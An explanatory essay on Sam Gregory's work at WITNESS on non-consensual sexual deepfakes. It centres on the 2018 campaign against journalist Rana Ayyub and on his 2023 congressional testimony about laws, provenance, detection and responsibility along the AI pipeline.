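# Sam Gregory on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and gender-based harms

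## Sexual deepfakes, Sam Gregory and the attack on Rana Ayyub in 2018

A non-consensual sexual deepfake is a sexual or nude image or video of a real person, made with AI without their consent. The great majority show women. Sam Gregory, who spent 25 years at the human rights organisation WITNESS, has argued that these deepfakes were the first widespread harm of AI-made media and remained its most common malicious use. He has pressed lawmakers, AI developers and platforms to act on that basis.

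Synthetic media means images, audio or video made or altered with AI, whether harmless, like a dubbed advertisement, or harmful, like a forged confession. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" (from "deep learning", a branch of AI, and "fake") posted pornographic videos in which the faces of well-known actresses replaced those of the performers. Journalists turned the username into a common noun, and people soon used it for faked speeches by politicians too.

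Nudify apps are later, simpler consumer tools that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. In March 2026, UN News (2026) described the tools for making sexual deepfakes as widely available, usually free and usable with very little technical skill.

Shallowfakes are misleading videos made without AI, either by ordinary editing or by giving real footage a false date, place or caption. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) prefers the near-synonym "cheapfake", and GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* lists typical cases: footage from one place passed off as another, crudely spliced sound clips, and doctored captions. Shallowfakes differ from deepfakes in how they are made, which has little to do with how much damage they do.

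The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as a deepfake. It grows as fakes improve because when the public trusts nothing, a wrongdoer can tell people to disbelieve everything, as the law professor Danielle Citron reasons in Stanford CIS's *How Deepfakes Scramble Our Sense of True and False*.

Gregory came to this work from video activism. According to WITNESS's notice of his departure, he joined the organisation, which helps people use video to defend human rights, in 2000 and led its programmes through the arrival of social media, then phone livestreaming, then generative AI. In 2018 he launched "Prepare, Don't Panic", which his contributor's biography, Tech Policy Press' *Sam Gregory*, calls the first global civil society initiative on deepfakes. He became Executive Director in 2023, stepped down on 28 August 2026, and has since been a visiting scholar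 at American University. The liar's dividend is an obvious danger for people who film abuses, since their work depends on people believing the footage. The attack on the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in April 2018, which Gregory later used as an example, exposed a different danger to the person doing the reporting.

### The fake quotations and the video

Ayyub is an investigative journalist based in Mumbai who self-published *Gujarat Files*, a book that grew out of her investigation into the 2002 Gujarat riots. She is Muslim and a persistent critic of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). In her May 2018 essay for The New York Times, *In India, Journalists Face Slut-Shaming and Rape Threats*, she wrote that an apparently coordinated campaign had targeted her with manipulated images and rape threats for years.

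Accounts differ on what set off the attack. In her first-hand account, Ayyub says the BBC and Al Jazeera had invited her to discuss India's protection of child sex abusers. The rape of an eight-year-old girl from Kashmir had become a national political issue, and BJP supporters had marched on behalf of the accused. The harassment began the day after Ayyub spoke. Women's Media Center's *Gaslighting, Stalking, Revenge Porn* attributes the attack to her reporting on the same crime. The American radio programme The World, introducing an interview with her in June 2019, attributed it to a critical article about the BJP. The Quint's *Story Needs to Be Told* reported that Ayyub, at a conference in Lisbon a few weeks after the attack, said it started with a speech at an Indian awards ceremony on 20 April about the stifling of free speech in newsrooms. These accounts are compatible, because she had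 criticised the government in several places within a short time. Nobody has identified the organisers, so nobody can say which remark provoked them.

A fake quotation came before the fake video. Chatterjee (2018) reports in *‘I couldn’t talk or sleep for three days’* that a Twitter account imitating the news channel Republic TV attributed to Ayyub a statement defending the human rights of child rapists and claiming that Muslims were no longer safe in India. Both Chatterjee and Ayyub's later police complaint date her discovery of the tweet to 22 April. Ayyub posted a denial, but a BJP member still quoted the tweet as genuine, and a second fake quoted her as saying that she hated India and Indians.

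A professional contact in the ruling party then sent Ayyub the video, warning that it would disturb her. It was a pornographic clip of two or three minutes with her face on another woman's body. She told The World that she froze and could not watch beyond three or four frames. She noticed that the body was not hers and the hair was not curly like hers, but thought that an ordinary viewer would look at the face and recognise her. Within hours people were sending her screenshots on WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook. She went to hospital with palpitations. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group, reported in *Indian freelancer receives graphic threats* (2018) that her address and phone number were also circulating on social media. In Lisbon, Ayyub described another fake tweet, which gave her address and phone number and presented her as sexually available. Men responded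 by sending her pictures of themselves and asking her price.

Some of the senders made the purpose plain. Chatterjee saw screenshots of the messages. In one, a Facebook user told Ayyub to look at what people had spread about her and never to speak about Hindus and Modi again.

The evidence for how far the video travelled, and who spread it, comes largely from Ayyub herself. She told The World that members of the ruling party shared it on their own Facebook and Twitter accounts, and that it was shared some 200,000 times after one party leader posted it on Twitter. But in her Lisbon talk a year earlier, she gave the same figure, two lakh in Indian counting, for the fake tweet about hating India. Either both posts reached that total or the figure shifted from one to the other in retelling. The Women's Media Center says thousands of people circulated the video, including on fan pages of BJP leaders,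 which the leaders themselves may not have run. The video certainly spread widely, but the share count and the direct involvement of named politicians are much less certain.

### Police, platforms and the United Nations

Ayyub told The World that police in New Delhi refused her complaint, saying it was "just a porn video". That was their initial response, but they did open a case. Chatterjee, writing on 26 April 2018, the day of the complaint, describes an officer who asked why Ayyub had not gone to a station in the area where she first saw the fake tweet, and who gave way only after much persuasion by her lawyer, Vrinda Grover. Ayyub said this took two hours. HuffPost India (2020) attributes the change of mind to her lawyers' threat to file the complaint under a procedure that lets any police station in India register a crime, wherever it took place.

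Registering the complaint did little to help Ayyub. In August 2018, four months later, an inspector wrote that the screenshot she had supplied lacked a web address. Ayyub replied that she had already handed over about 90 pages of printouts with digital copies and had made a statement before a magistrate. One of her lawyers, Ratna Appnender, left a meeting that month convinced that the police did not know how to investigate such a case. On 8 July 2020, the police wrote that they had failed to identify the culprits and were closing the case as "untraced". HuffPost India then checked the 18 Twitter accounts in her original complaint and found that 14 were still active.

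The platforms were also slow to act. Ayyub says that Facebook and Twitter "looked the other way" when she complained, and that the officials she spoke to, especially at Twitter India, would not concede that their services had helped spread the video. Twitter mostly sent her a standard reply that the accounts had not broken its rules. In a statement to The World in June 2019, fourteen months after the attack, a Facebook spokesperson said that the company's ban on misusing intimate images covered manufactured ones, and that it had removed the original video from Facebook and Instagram and taken steps to stop it from reappearing. The statement did not include a removal date. Ayyub said in the same broadcast that a screenshot still appeared on her timeline some days when she published a critical story. The companies were acting under their own rules, years before some laws required them to remove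 such material.

On 24 May 2018 five UN special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on human rights, called on India to protect Ayyub. In their statement, which appears in full in Scoop's *Call on India to protect journalist Rana Ayyub* (2018), they said her life was at serious risk and recalled the journalist Gauri Lankesh, whose murder in September 2017 had also followed death threats. They were alarmed that the faked video had triggered new threats against Ayyub. They noted that police had begun investigating ten days after her complaint and that she had reportedly received no protection. Ayyub told her audience in Lisbon that the only response she got at home was being asked why she had gone to the UN.

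### Whether the video was a deepfake

Nobody has established how the video was made. Reports from April 2018 call her face "morphed", which in Indian usage can mean ordinary photo or video editing as well as AI. Ayyub said in 2019 that she had known nothing about deepfakes before the attack. Three days before it, she had seen a tweet from a newspaper publisher who expected deepfakes to reach India and be used to discredit women, but she had not read further. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 769* labels the content AI-generated, but the two items it cites are her essay and a later commentary on deepfakes. The police never found the maker, and no forensic examination seems to have been published.

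AI face-swapping is plausible because the technique had been public for some months. The most frequently cited deepfake attack on a journalist may instead have been a shallowfake, made without AI. That possibility makes the case weaker evidence of what AI had done by 2018, but the case is equally good evidence of what a fake sexual video does to the woman in it, however it was made.

The use of a deepfake is less in doubt in a second episode, but the episode is less well corroborated. On 8 November 2024 a right-wing account on X published Ayyub's phone number and asked followers to harass her. *Indian journalist Rana Ayyub tailed by officials, harassed after number leaked* (2024) reports that she told CPJ she received at least 200 calls and explicit messages through the night. About a week later, according to Clarion India's *Journalist Rana Ayub Targeted by Deepfake Video After Doxxing Attack*,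 she wrote on Instagram that her harassers had gone further and made a pornographic deepfake of her. That report relies on her post. The International Federation of Journalists (IFJ) condemned the leak on 21 November in *India* (2024) but did not mention a video. CPJ's *Letter to Navi Mumbai Commissioner of Police* (2025) said that, a year after the leak, she had heard of no progress on her complaint about it and had just received new death threats from a caller who knew her address and her father's whereabouts.

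### Silence without deception

The people closest to Ayyub did not believe the video. She told The World that her family and friends stood by her and "did not question me at all". She still stayed off Twitter and Facebook for two to three months because she was afraid that if she did anything, someone would share the video again. The video made it risky for her to speak, since anything she published could prompt hostile readers to repost it, whether or not anyone believed it was real.

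The fake tweets were somewhat different because they made false claims about Ayyub's opinions, and she could answer them by saying the account was an imitation. Some people who had believed the quotation could then change their minds, though the threats continued. A denial does much less against a sexual image. Ayyub said she felt "naked for the world", and that feeling did not depend on anyone mistaking the body for hers. According to guidance from Reporters Without Borders (RSF, 2026), deepfakes used to harass journalists aim to humiliate, not to deceive, and serve as ammunition for groups already hostile to the target. A forensic report on the video would have given Ayyub's family no new information and would not have stopped others from posting it.

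This point can be overstated, because Ayyub did mind that strangers might be fooled. It was the first thing that bothered her about the face, and some of the men who wrote to her may have been fooled. No one can separate the video's effect from that of the fake quotations, the published address and the death threats, which all arrived within days. Her own accounts also differ. The Quint's report of her Lisbon talk says she broke down over the reaction to the second fake tweet, but a year later she said the video broke her. The case does support a narrower but still important claim, that a fake can drive someone from public conversation without deceiving anyone whose opinion she values.

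Her silence was also only partial. During those months she published the New York Times essay and spoke in Lisbon, but she gave up her daily presence on social media, where the abuse reached her. She said the video made her much more careful, and that she began to ask herself whether she had been wrong to post personal pictures at all. For a time she avoided talking about deepfakes in interviews, because few people in India had heard of them and she was afraid of giving the idea to someone with a grudge against a woman.

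## How Gregory came to put attacks on women first, 2018 to 2022

In its first post on deepfakes, in July 2018, WITNESS described five kinds of disruption: edits that add things to real footage or remove them, convincing doubles of real people that could incite violence, remixed news, perpetrators who dismiss incriminating video as a deepfake, and more falsehoods than fact-checkers can handle. Sexual abuse was not on the list, and pornography came up only in a remark on how people had first used deepfakes. In a companion survey of remedies, WITNESS suggested nine areas of experience that might offer lessons, each phrased as a question. They included banknotes, spam and drug resistance, and the ninth was existing attacks on people because of their gender.

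Both posts grew out of a meeting that WITNESS held on 11 June 2018, about seven weeks after the attack on Ayyub, with First Draft, a project on misinformation then based at Harvard. The thirty participants were technologists, researchers and journalists, mostly from Silicon Valley and elsewhere in the United States. WITNESS's report on the meeting, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), cites Ayyub, with her first name misspelt "Ranya", as the latest example of faked images stirring up attacks on women in public life. It also includes gender-based attacks on human rights defenders and journalists as one of its 27 threat scenarios. But WITNESS left attacks on women out of both the report's eight recommendations and its summary of the scenarios, a list of five kinds of disruption that it reused in the July post.

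WITNESS had called the meeting to discuss threats to public trust, journalism and human rights documentation. The report highlighted the observation that people should worry less about convincing fakes than about being unable to prove that anything is real. A sexual deepfake doesn't fit that concern well because, as Ayyub's case showed, it can do harm without deceiving anyone. WITNESS noted in passing that the audience for many malicious deepfakes knows the material is not real, but it drew no conclusion from this. Its list of groups missing from the meeting included people from the Global South, marginalised communities in the US and Europe, legal and policy specialists, and artists, but not people who work on sexual violence.

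These texts are better evidence of WITNESS's priorities than of Gregory's. He was the contact for the report and both posts, but they don't show what he argued in the discussions, because the participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said but not who said it.

### The change in 2019

In June 2019, WITNESS (2019) made twelve recommendations in an updated survey of remedies. The first was to use calmer rhetoric, and the second was to "recognize existing harms" from gender-based violence and cyberbullying. WITNESS did not say whether it had ranked them. It also reported that press-protection groups were starting to consider how newsrooms should support journalists, particularly women, who faced sexual deepfakes, which it now called an established form of attack. WITNESS later strengthened the second recommendation to "name and address existing harms"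 on its project page, *Prepare, Don't Panic*.

WITNESS gave no reason for the change. The events of the intervening year may be enough to explain it, since the political deepfakes people had feared in 2018 had mostly not appeared, while sexual ones kept appearing. Gregory drew this contrast himself at a workshop in São Paulo on 25 July 2019. According to the write-up in WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2019), he said that deepfakes were already doing harm through gender-based violence but not yet through disinformation, though he expected that to follow. This seems to be his first dated statement of the point.

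Gregory did not make this point everywhere. DFRLab (2019), a disinformation research group, covered a talk he gave earlier that summer in which he warned that paranoia about deepfakes could lead people to doubt everything they saw. The lab itself concluded from the talk that shallowfakes deserved attention first.

### What the workshops contributed

WITNESS held three regional workshops, starting in São Paulo, because lawmakers and companies were discussing remedies mainly in Washington, Brussels and Silicon Valley. More than 25 journalists, fact-checkers, technologists and activists attended the São Paulo workshop. They listed eight threats, with attacks on the reputation of journalists and activists first and sexual images of public figures second.

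Thirty people from six African countries, Britain and Italy met in Pretoria on 26 November 2019 and sorted threats with coloured stickers. Johnson's *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes* records that they counted gender-based attacks on the credibility of human rights defenders and journalists among the priorities that needed the most cooperation. They put "revenge porn" in a separate group of threats they considered important but straightforward to address, which was far too hopeful given how little the police and the platforms had done for Ayyub.

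One of the Pretoria participants described the motive as shaming women and reinforcing patriarchal attitudes. The group expected that deepfakes might soon target black women who show off a glamorous life on social media. Someone pointed out that women had used a channel to speak safely during the #MeToo movement, and that men they named as abusers responded by opening criminal cases against them.

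The activists in Pretoria were also more afraid of their own governments than of a foreign power faking a senior official's words, which tended to be the worry in American discussions. They feared that their governments might fake a video to justify police action or discredit a movement's leader. WITNESS (2019) had first noticed this concern in Brazil, and concluded that people's fears depended heavily on how far their government tolerated dissent. Ayyub's account fits the pattern, since she blamed members of her own country's ruling party for spreading the video.

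The third workshop took place near Kuala Lumpur on 3 March 2020, with 35 participants. Each had twelve stickers to distribute among threats grouped in ten categories. WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020) reports that the category with the most support was "zero trust", a world in which nobody believes anything, while the single threat with the most support was gender-based attacks. The two results can differ because a category's score adds up the stickers on several threats. Participants could also put any number of their stickers on one threat, so a few people with strong feelings could have changed the result.

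Workshop participants heard about a case from Indonesia that shows this kind of abuse did not need AI. In 2019 someone shared a woman activist's phone number, with fake pictures of her in compromising poses, on dating apps and in WhatsApp groups. She then received between 300 and 5,000 requests a day for "services". WITNESS's account does not suggest that anyone used AI to make the pictures.

The workshops are useful for cases like this one and for what participants understood about motives, but they are weak evidence of how common each threat was. WITNESS chose whom to invite, and the groups were small. Participants also heard a presentation on deepfakes and gender-based violence before they voted on their priorities, so the votes cannot independently confirm what WITNESS already believed. One woman in Pretoria said the session had broadened her understanding of the subject.

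### The argument by 2020

Gregory's statements in several texts from late 2019 onward add up to a four-step argument, though his colleagues supplied some of the detail.

Gregory starts from abuse that existed long before deepfakes. His colleague Dia Kayyali told the workshop near Kuala Lumpur that harassers were already sending women threats, publishing their addresses, doctoring photographs of them and setting up fake profiles in their names. Kayyali added that women who are vulnerable in more than one way, such as journalists from a religious minority, tend to be the first harmed by a new technology.

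AI makes one of these methods easier. Presenters at the same workshop said that a convincing fake of a face had once needed about 500 source images but that researchers could now make one with 16. In *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies*, a chapter for journalists in the 2020 *Verification Handbook*, Gregory wrote that good deepfakes still required considerable computing power, skill and finishing work. But an abuser who wants to humiliate someone does not need a good one, and Gregory later observed that apps were making it easier to produce something "impactful but perhaps not believable".

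The third step is that people use the cheaper method against the same targets. In an interview on 4 December 2019, European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Gregory said that most deepfakes were still non-consensual sexual content, and that people were using them "in the same ways and spaces as before", against public figures, activists, journalists and ordinary people. In the handbook chapter, he names Ayyub in a single sentence, under the first of seven threats. He says that women journalists like her were attacked with "modified videos", a term that sensibly leaves open whether AI was involved. The rest of the chapter is mostly about checking footage, and contains no advice for a journalist who is herself the target.

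Gregory addressed the last step, withdrawal from public life, most plainly in DW's *In-Depth Interview*, which he gave to a project of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The interview is undated but probably took place between mid-2020 and January 2021, because he mentions Sensity, the name that the research company Deeptrace adopted in 2020, and speaks of Donald Trump as president. "Indisputably the greatest range of malicious synthetic media is targeting women," he told DW. Asked where the impact was highest, he pointed to individual women and their ability to take part in the public sphere, when journalists and public figures faced growing harassment.

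The evidence for the first two steps is good, but the evidence for the third is weaker than it looks. Deeptrace counted sexual deepfakes, and Gregory describes the people in them as celebrities, pornographic actresses and ordinary people. He does not mention journalists or activists, so the figures support only a claim about women in general. For women journalists and activists, he had individual cases, above all Ayyub's, and the fears that people expressed at the workshops. He also had little evidence in these years that victims withdraw from public life, and Ayyub withdrew only in part.

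### "Earliest" and "most common" are separate claims

Gregory makes claims about both when sexual deepfakes appeared and how many there are, and the evidence on timing is stronger. Sexual deepfakes and the word "deepfake" both date from late 2017. WITNESS described two videos of the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari, in which AI matched his lips to speech in other languages, as the first widespread political use of deepfakes. Those videos appeared in early 2020, more than two years later.

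It is harder to say how widespread sexual deepfakes were in absolute terms. In June 2019 WITNESS still wrote that there had been no widespread use of deepfakes at all. Sexual abuse could account for nearly all deepfakes even if deepfakes were uncommon. Gregory made roughly this point in the handbook, where he said deepfakes were not yet widespread outside non-consensual sexual imagery.

He relied on Deeptrace, a Netherlands-based company that tracked deepfake videos online, for the claim about quantity. In September 2019 it estimated that 96% of these videos were pornographic, which Gregory rounded to "over 95%". The meaning of the figure shifted a little as others repeated it. The Southeast Asian report gives it as the share of deepfake videos online that are pornography targeting women. In the South African report, Johnson gives it as the share of deepfakes online that aim to harass, bully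 and violate women. Johnson's version extends the figure from videos to all deepfakes and adds a motive, which can't be established by counting videos.

Out of every 100 videos counted, 96 were sexual and 4 were not. For sexual videos to lose their majority, the count would have to have missed more than 92 non-sexual videos for every 100 videos it found, even if it missed no sexual ones. So even allowing for a good deal of error, sexual videos were plainly the most common deepfake videos that anyone could find on the public internet in 2019.

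A count of public videos leaves out what people send each other privately. The video of Ayyub, for example, spread partly through WhatsApp. Political rumours also spread in closed groups, so including material from those groups could raise or lower the percentage, although the number of sexual deepfakes counted could only rise.

A count of videos also leaves out still images. This omission was becoming serious, since a nudify app needs only a photograph, and Johnson's report already mentions apps that could undress women but not men. WITNESS's list of press coverage includes a CNET story that quoted the organisation and described a bot that forged nudes from ordinary pictures.

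Counting videos also doesn't measure the number of victims, because a hundred videos may show a hundred women or one famous actress a hundred times. Each video counts once, however much damage it does. A clip of a film star on a pornography site adds as much to the total as a clip that strangers send to a reporter along with her home address, though the second may do far more to stop someone working.

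### Sexual deepfakes and the liar's dividend

In the December 2019 interview in which he said most deepfakes were sexual, Gregory also said that problems with deepfakes were "as likely" to come from false claims of fakery as from deepfakes themselves. Community groups in Rio's favelas had told WITNESS that officials would use the existence of deepfakes to challenge the groups' footage of police violence. The groups also expected deepfakes to add to the smears their leaders already faced from doctored photographs.

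The two statements can both be true because they measure different things. When an official calls a genuine video a deepfake, there is no deepfake for Deeptrace to count. Suppose that in one month people posted 100 deepfake videos, 96 of them sexual, and officials falsely dismissed 200 genuine videos. Sexual abuse would be the most common use of deepfakes, but there would be more false denials than sexual deepfakes. These numbers are invented, and nobody had real figures for denials.

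WITNESS's own caseload could not supply them either, because of how cases reach it. The organisation later set up a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, gives people on the front line access to forensic expertise and detection tools they otherwise lack. GIJN reported that in a pilot, a network of about 40 experts analysed dozens of suspicious clips. Fact-checkers turn to a service like this when they cannot tell whether a recording is real, as can happen when a politician dismisses one as a deepfake. A woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake already knows it is fake. She needs someone to take it down and find out who made it, so she is more likely to go to a platform, a lawyer or the police. Politicians' denials would therefore be prominent in WITNESS's casework even if sexual deepfakes were many times more common overall.

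Gregory distinguished between how common a harm was and how serious it was. In WITNESS's *In Conversation With National Endowment for Democracy*, he told the American foundation that "the most serious ramification" of deepfakes was the further damage to people's trust in shared information. In the DW interview, he put women first as targets, but his list of four concerns from the workshops began with the liar's dividend and placed gender-based violence third. His 2021 essay for WIRED was about how cries of "deepfake" undermine genuine footage from countries such as Myanmar.

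## What he asked of lawmakers, AI developers and platforms, 2019 to 2024

Gregory testified to the US Congress twice in the autumn of 2023, at a Senate hearing on AI transparency on 12 September and a House hearing on deepfakes on 8 November. By then, making a sexual deepfake no longer took the computing power and skill he had described in 2020. In his written testimony to the House, *Advances in Deepfake Technology*, Gregory (2023) included replacing a clothed body with a plausible nude one among the things widely available tools could do. This technique, the one best suited to humiliating someone, was easy, while a truly convincing face-swap was still beyond most people.

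Indicator, a publication about online deception, also puts the turning point in 2023. Before then, abusers mostly put the faces of prominent women into pornographic videos. General-purpose AI models then let anyone target any woman using a single photograph of her.

Gregory also cited recent cases of this abuse in schools in the United States, Spain and Brazil. Boys at a New Jersey high school had circulated AI-made pornographic images of about a dozen female classmates, according to the hearing record, *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, 2024). David Doermann, a computer scientist who had run research on manipulated media at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, told members he understood that some parents had excused it as boys being boys.

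Search engines made the images easy to find. Gregory told the House that typing a public figure's name plus "deepfakes" was enough to find them. Victims sometimes learn of the abuse through a search too. Fortune (2023) describes how Noelle Martin, an Australian, searched for a picture of herself out of curiosity in about 2013 and found pornographic fakes. She has never learned who made them.

### The count of videos in 2023

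To show that the problem was growing, Gregory cited an analysis published by WIRED in October 2023 (copy in AI Incident Database, 2023). An independent researcher, who stayed anonymous for fear of harassment, had counted at least 244,625 videos uploaded over seven years to the 35 leading websites that host sexual deepfake videos. That total included 113,000 uploaded in the first nine months of 2023, compared with 73,000 in all of 2022. The researcher forecast that more videos would be uploaded in 2023 than in all earlier years combined.

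The forecast was safe. Subtracting the 2023 uploads from the total leaves about 131,600 for the earlier years, and matching that number would take about 18,600 more uploads in the last three months of 2023. At the pace of the first nine months, that would take about six weeks.

The count may not show how many videos were made. WIRED and Gregory both wrote of videos "produced", but the researcher counted uploads, and people can upload an old video again or post one video to several sites. Gregory warned that the figure excluded social media, private sharing and manipulated photographs. Like Deeptrace's count, it therefore missed most of what nudify apps make, including still images like those in the New Jersey case.

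Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, quoted Deeptrace's figure from four years earlier that 96% of deepfakes were sexual, and Nancy Mace, its Republican chair, put the share at more than 90%. A count of sexual videos can't show that share either.

### A law on synthetic sexual images

Gregory's first recommendation to the House was a federal law on specific harms, beginning with non-consensual AI-generated sexual images. He asked Congress to consult the people most harmed by deepfakes when drafting it, and to protect satire and other speech. He had earlier told Senator Maria Cantwell that there was room for legislation on non-consensual sexual images, AI-generated sexual abuse images of children and, potentially, political advertisements (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

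Mace pointed out that a US federal statute let people sue over the release of real intimate images but not over deepfakes. Spencer Overton, a law professor, added that almost every state had a law against "revenge porn" but that these laws did not clearly cover fakes. Gregory proposed extending federal law to synthetic content that serves the same purpose as revenge porn, and making it accessible globally, because WITNESS saw such cases all over the world. He also wanted clearer liability for individuals, and thought it unreasonable that victims had to find every copy of an image and send a separate request for each.

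He said little more about what the law should contain. He did not say whether making an image without sharing it should be an offence, how quickly a platform should have to remove one, or how it should check that a complaint is genuine. Congress later answered some of these questions in the Take It Down Act.

Overton answered the same question more specifically. He wanted criminal and civil penalties, liability for distributors as well as creators, and no heavy burden of proving intent. The last point matters a great deal in practice. Representative William Timmons remarked that revenge porn laws assume the offender wants retribution, and a boy who fakes a nude of a classmate to amuse his friends may bear her no grudge. Connolly raised the case of a satirist who uses AI to show a politician as the emperor with no clothes. Gregory wanted to protect satire but did not say how a court should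 tell such a picture from sexual abuse.

Mace had asked the witnesses to be brief, and Gregory wanted Congress to consult victims first, which gave him a reason not to offer a finished text. But his written testimony ran to seventeen pages, and he could at least have listed the choices the drafters would face.

Individual liability also applies only to people who can be identified, however the law is drafted, and nobody identified the perpetrators in Martin's case or Ayyub's.

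### Provenance, watermarks and detection

Timmons asked whether a law could solve this problem by requiring AI-made media to carry an internet address, a location and a time, and by making it illegal to create such media without them. Doermann answered that people who make abusive images would ignore such a rule.

Gregory told both hearings that provenance should record how a piece of media was made without identifying its maker. A government could use identifying data to track down a satirist or a person who films police violence, and survivors of domestic violence may need anonymity to stay safe. He accepted that the law might require disclosure of AI use in certain cases, but he wanted provenance to be voluntary for ordinary footage.

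This protects people like Ayyub from their governments, but it also means that she could not have learned from a provenance record who made the video. The record could still identify the tool. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells provenance technology, told the House that police could trace abusive images more easily if AI models marked everything they produced. A mark that identifies only the model would lead investigators to a company, which is useful if the company has legal duties.

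The two main techniques are provenance metadata and invisible watermarks. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about how it was made and edited, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. Gregory favoured the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). WITNESS was a member of the coalition, and he had co-chaired its taskforce on threats and harms. An invisible watermark is a signal in the pixels that software can read but people cannot see. Gregory acknowledged that people can remove watermarking from open-source generators, whose code anyone may change, and he cited an estimate that such models had already produced more than 11 billion images.

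Detection means working out afterwards whether a file is AI-made. Gregory thought it unlikely to exceed 85 to 90% accuracy in real conditions, even with several techniques combined. He asked for federal research money and for journalists, human rights defenders and election officials to have better access to detection. Doermann explained that platforms could not rely on even a much better detector, because one that checked 100 million images a day with 99.9% accuracy would still misjudge 100,000 of them.

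Even a perfect detector would be of limited use to a woman whose face is in a sexual deepfake. Gregory made this point near the end of his opening statement to the House, where he called provenance and detection "not as relevant" to these images because "real versus fake is often beside the point", and said they needed other responses. This qualification is missing from the written testimony, where provenance and detection take up about seven of the seventeen pages, while sexual deepfakes get one paragraph among the harms and another among the recommendations. Someone who read only the written version could easily conclude that labelling was his main answer to the abuse he had put first.

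A label might reassure an employer or a relative who would otherwise believe the image was real, but it doesn't remove the image.

In early 2024, while explaining for the Carnegie Council the different things people mean by "watermarking", Gregory described fingerprinting, a technique that suits the problem better. Software computes a code from a file and uses it to find duplicates. A platform that has removed an image can use the code to block further uploads without deciding whether the image is real. On participating platforms, that would have addressed Ayyub's fear that someone would post the video again. But Gregory mentioned fingerprinting only to clarify the terminology and did not propose it as a remedy for sexual deepfakes.

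### Pipeline responsibility

Gregory's broadest proposal was pipeline responsibility. In his written testimony, he names five groups that share this responsibility: those who build the underlying AI models, those who sell tools based on them, those who make synthetic media, those who publish or distribute it, and those who view it. He wanted testing before release, outside audits, and assessments of the effect on human rights to support these duties. He told the Carnegie Council that human rights groups had been right to focus on social media companies but now had to hold the rest of the pipeline responsible too.

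The stated purpose was again mostly to help people tell what is real. A watermark added by the model builder achieves little if the platform cannot read it, so everyone involved has to cooperate. But the same division of duties can apply to sexual images, as an invented example shows. Where Gregory left a duty vague, the example uses a plausible version.

Imagine a reporter on a regional newspaper who writes about a mayor's contracts. One of the mayor's supporters wants to shame her into stopping.

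When a company releases an image model for anyone to download, a stranger can adapt it to produce nudes and put the altered version online. If the company had a duty to test the model before release, it might remove much of the model's ability to make sexual images of real people, which would make this kind of adaptation harder but not impossible. In written answers to senators, published in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gregory warned that completely open systems put vulnerable people at greater risk from models that users have adapted for this purpose. He suggested building watermarks into the training data or the model itself, and requiring open-source versions to keep them. Watermarks would help to trace a fake but would not prevent someone from making it.

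Gregory's five groups include distributors of media but not distributors of models, so the website where the stranger posts the altered model does not clearly fit any of them. This is a serious omission. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes one platform with nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake generators. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since 2022, and 96% of the generators targeted identifiable women.

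Next, a developer builds the altered model into a nudify app, and the supporter uploads the reporter's portrait from the newspaper's website. A legal duty to prevent such images could help most at this stage. A general photo editor could comply by refusing the request, but an app that exists only to undress people could not comply and would have to close. If the duty works, the image is never made, and the reporter doesn't have to get it removed or explain it.

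Data privacy law, which Gregory also recommended, would help less at this point. He told senators that companies should ask people before using their data to train AI. Such a rule might keep the reporter's photographs out of a training set, but it would not stop the supporter from copying a portrait that her newspaper had published. Martin suspects that someone copied a picture from her own social media page in much the same way.

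In his oral evidence, the duty Gregory tied most directly to sexual deepfakes was that of search engines to remove sites for such images from their results. If the app works and the supporter posts the image on one of these sites, people who look up the reporter's name could find it through a search engine. Removing the site from the results would leave the image online but hide it from most of her readers, sources and future employers.

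The supporter then posts the picture and her phone number on a social network. The platform could remove every copy after one complaint, use fingerprinting to block new ones and suspend the account. But it cannot make people forget what they have seen or control copies in another company's private messaging service.

Gregory counted viewers among the responsible groups, but he insisted that they should not bear the main burden of working out what is AI-made. A label might stop a viewer from believing a deepfake is real, but whether they forward it depends more on decency or on a law against sharing it.

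### Whether early duties can work

The example contains the best reply to the complaint that Gregory's remedies suit political fakes better than sexual ones. Duties on model builders and app makers apply before an image exists, whatever viewers would believe about it, and without the victim having to report anything.

Doermann doubted that control at this stage was still possible. He said the technology was "a genie that is out of the bottle" and that anyone could already download it to a laptop. Ibrahim answered that each additional model with safeguards pushes abusers towards models that are harder to use.

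Ibrahim's argument is more convincing about ordinary abusers. If the change in 2023 was that people no longer needed skill, taking away the easy tools should stop many of those who have none, such as most schoolboys. It will do little against a determined person who already has a copy of a suitable model. The mayor's supporter could be either kind of abuser. An organised campaign like the one against Ayyub would probably include somebody who could run the software, so early duties may protect schoolgirls better than they protect the journalists and activists whom Gregory had most in mind.

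The reply goes further than Gregory's own text. He asked for accountability at each stage but left it to others to say what an app maker must refuse to do.

### Conditions for removing content

In a December 2019 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, Gregory said that any law or platform policy should be transparent and narrow enough that people in power cannot abuse it, and that anyone whose content a platform removes should have a right of appeal. He gave Syria as an example. Platforms had used AI to find graphic violence and terrorist material, and by his account they took down hundreds of thousands of videos that were evidence of war crimes.

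He also feared that American and European rules would become global law in practice, because the same few companies would apply them everywhere. In some countries those companies face more government pressure and employ too few people to make good decisions.

He objected to the scope of bans on "deceptive" content, such as a new Californian law on elections, because he thought officials elsewhere could copy them and use them against legitimate political speech. A law on sexual deepfakes is less open to this misuse, because a court has to decide whether the image is sexual, whether it shows an identifiable person and whether she consented, and can do so without ruling on whether political speech is true.

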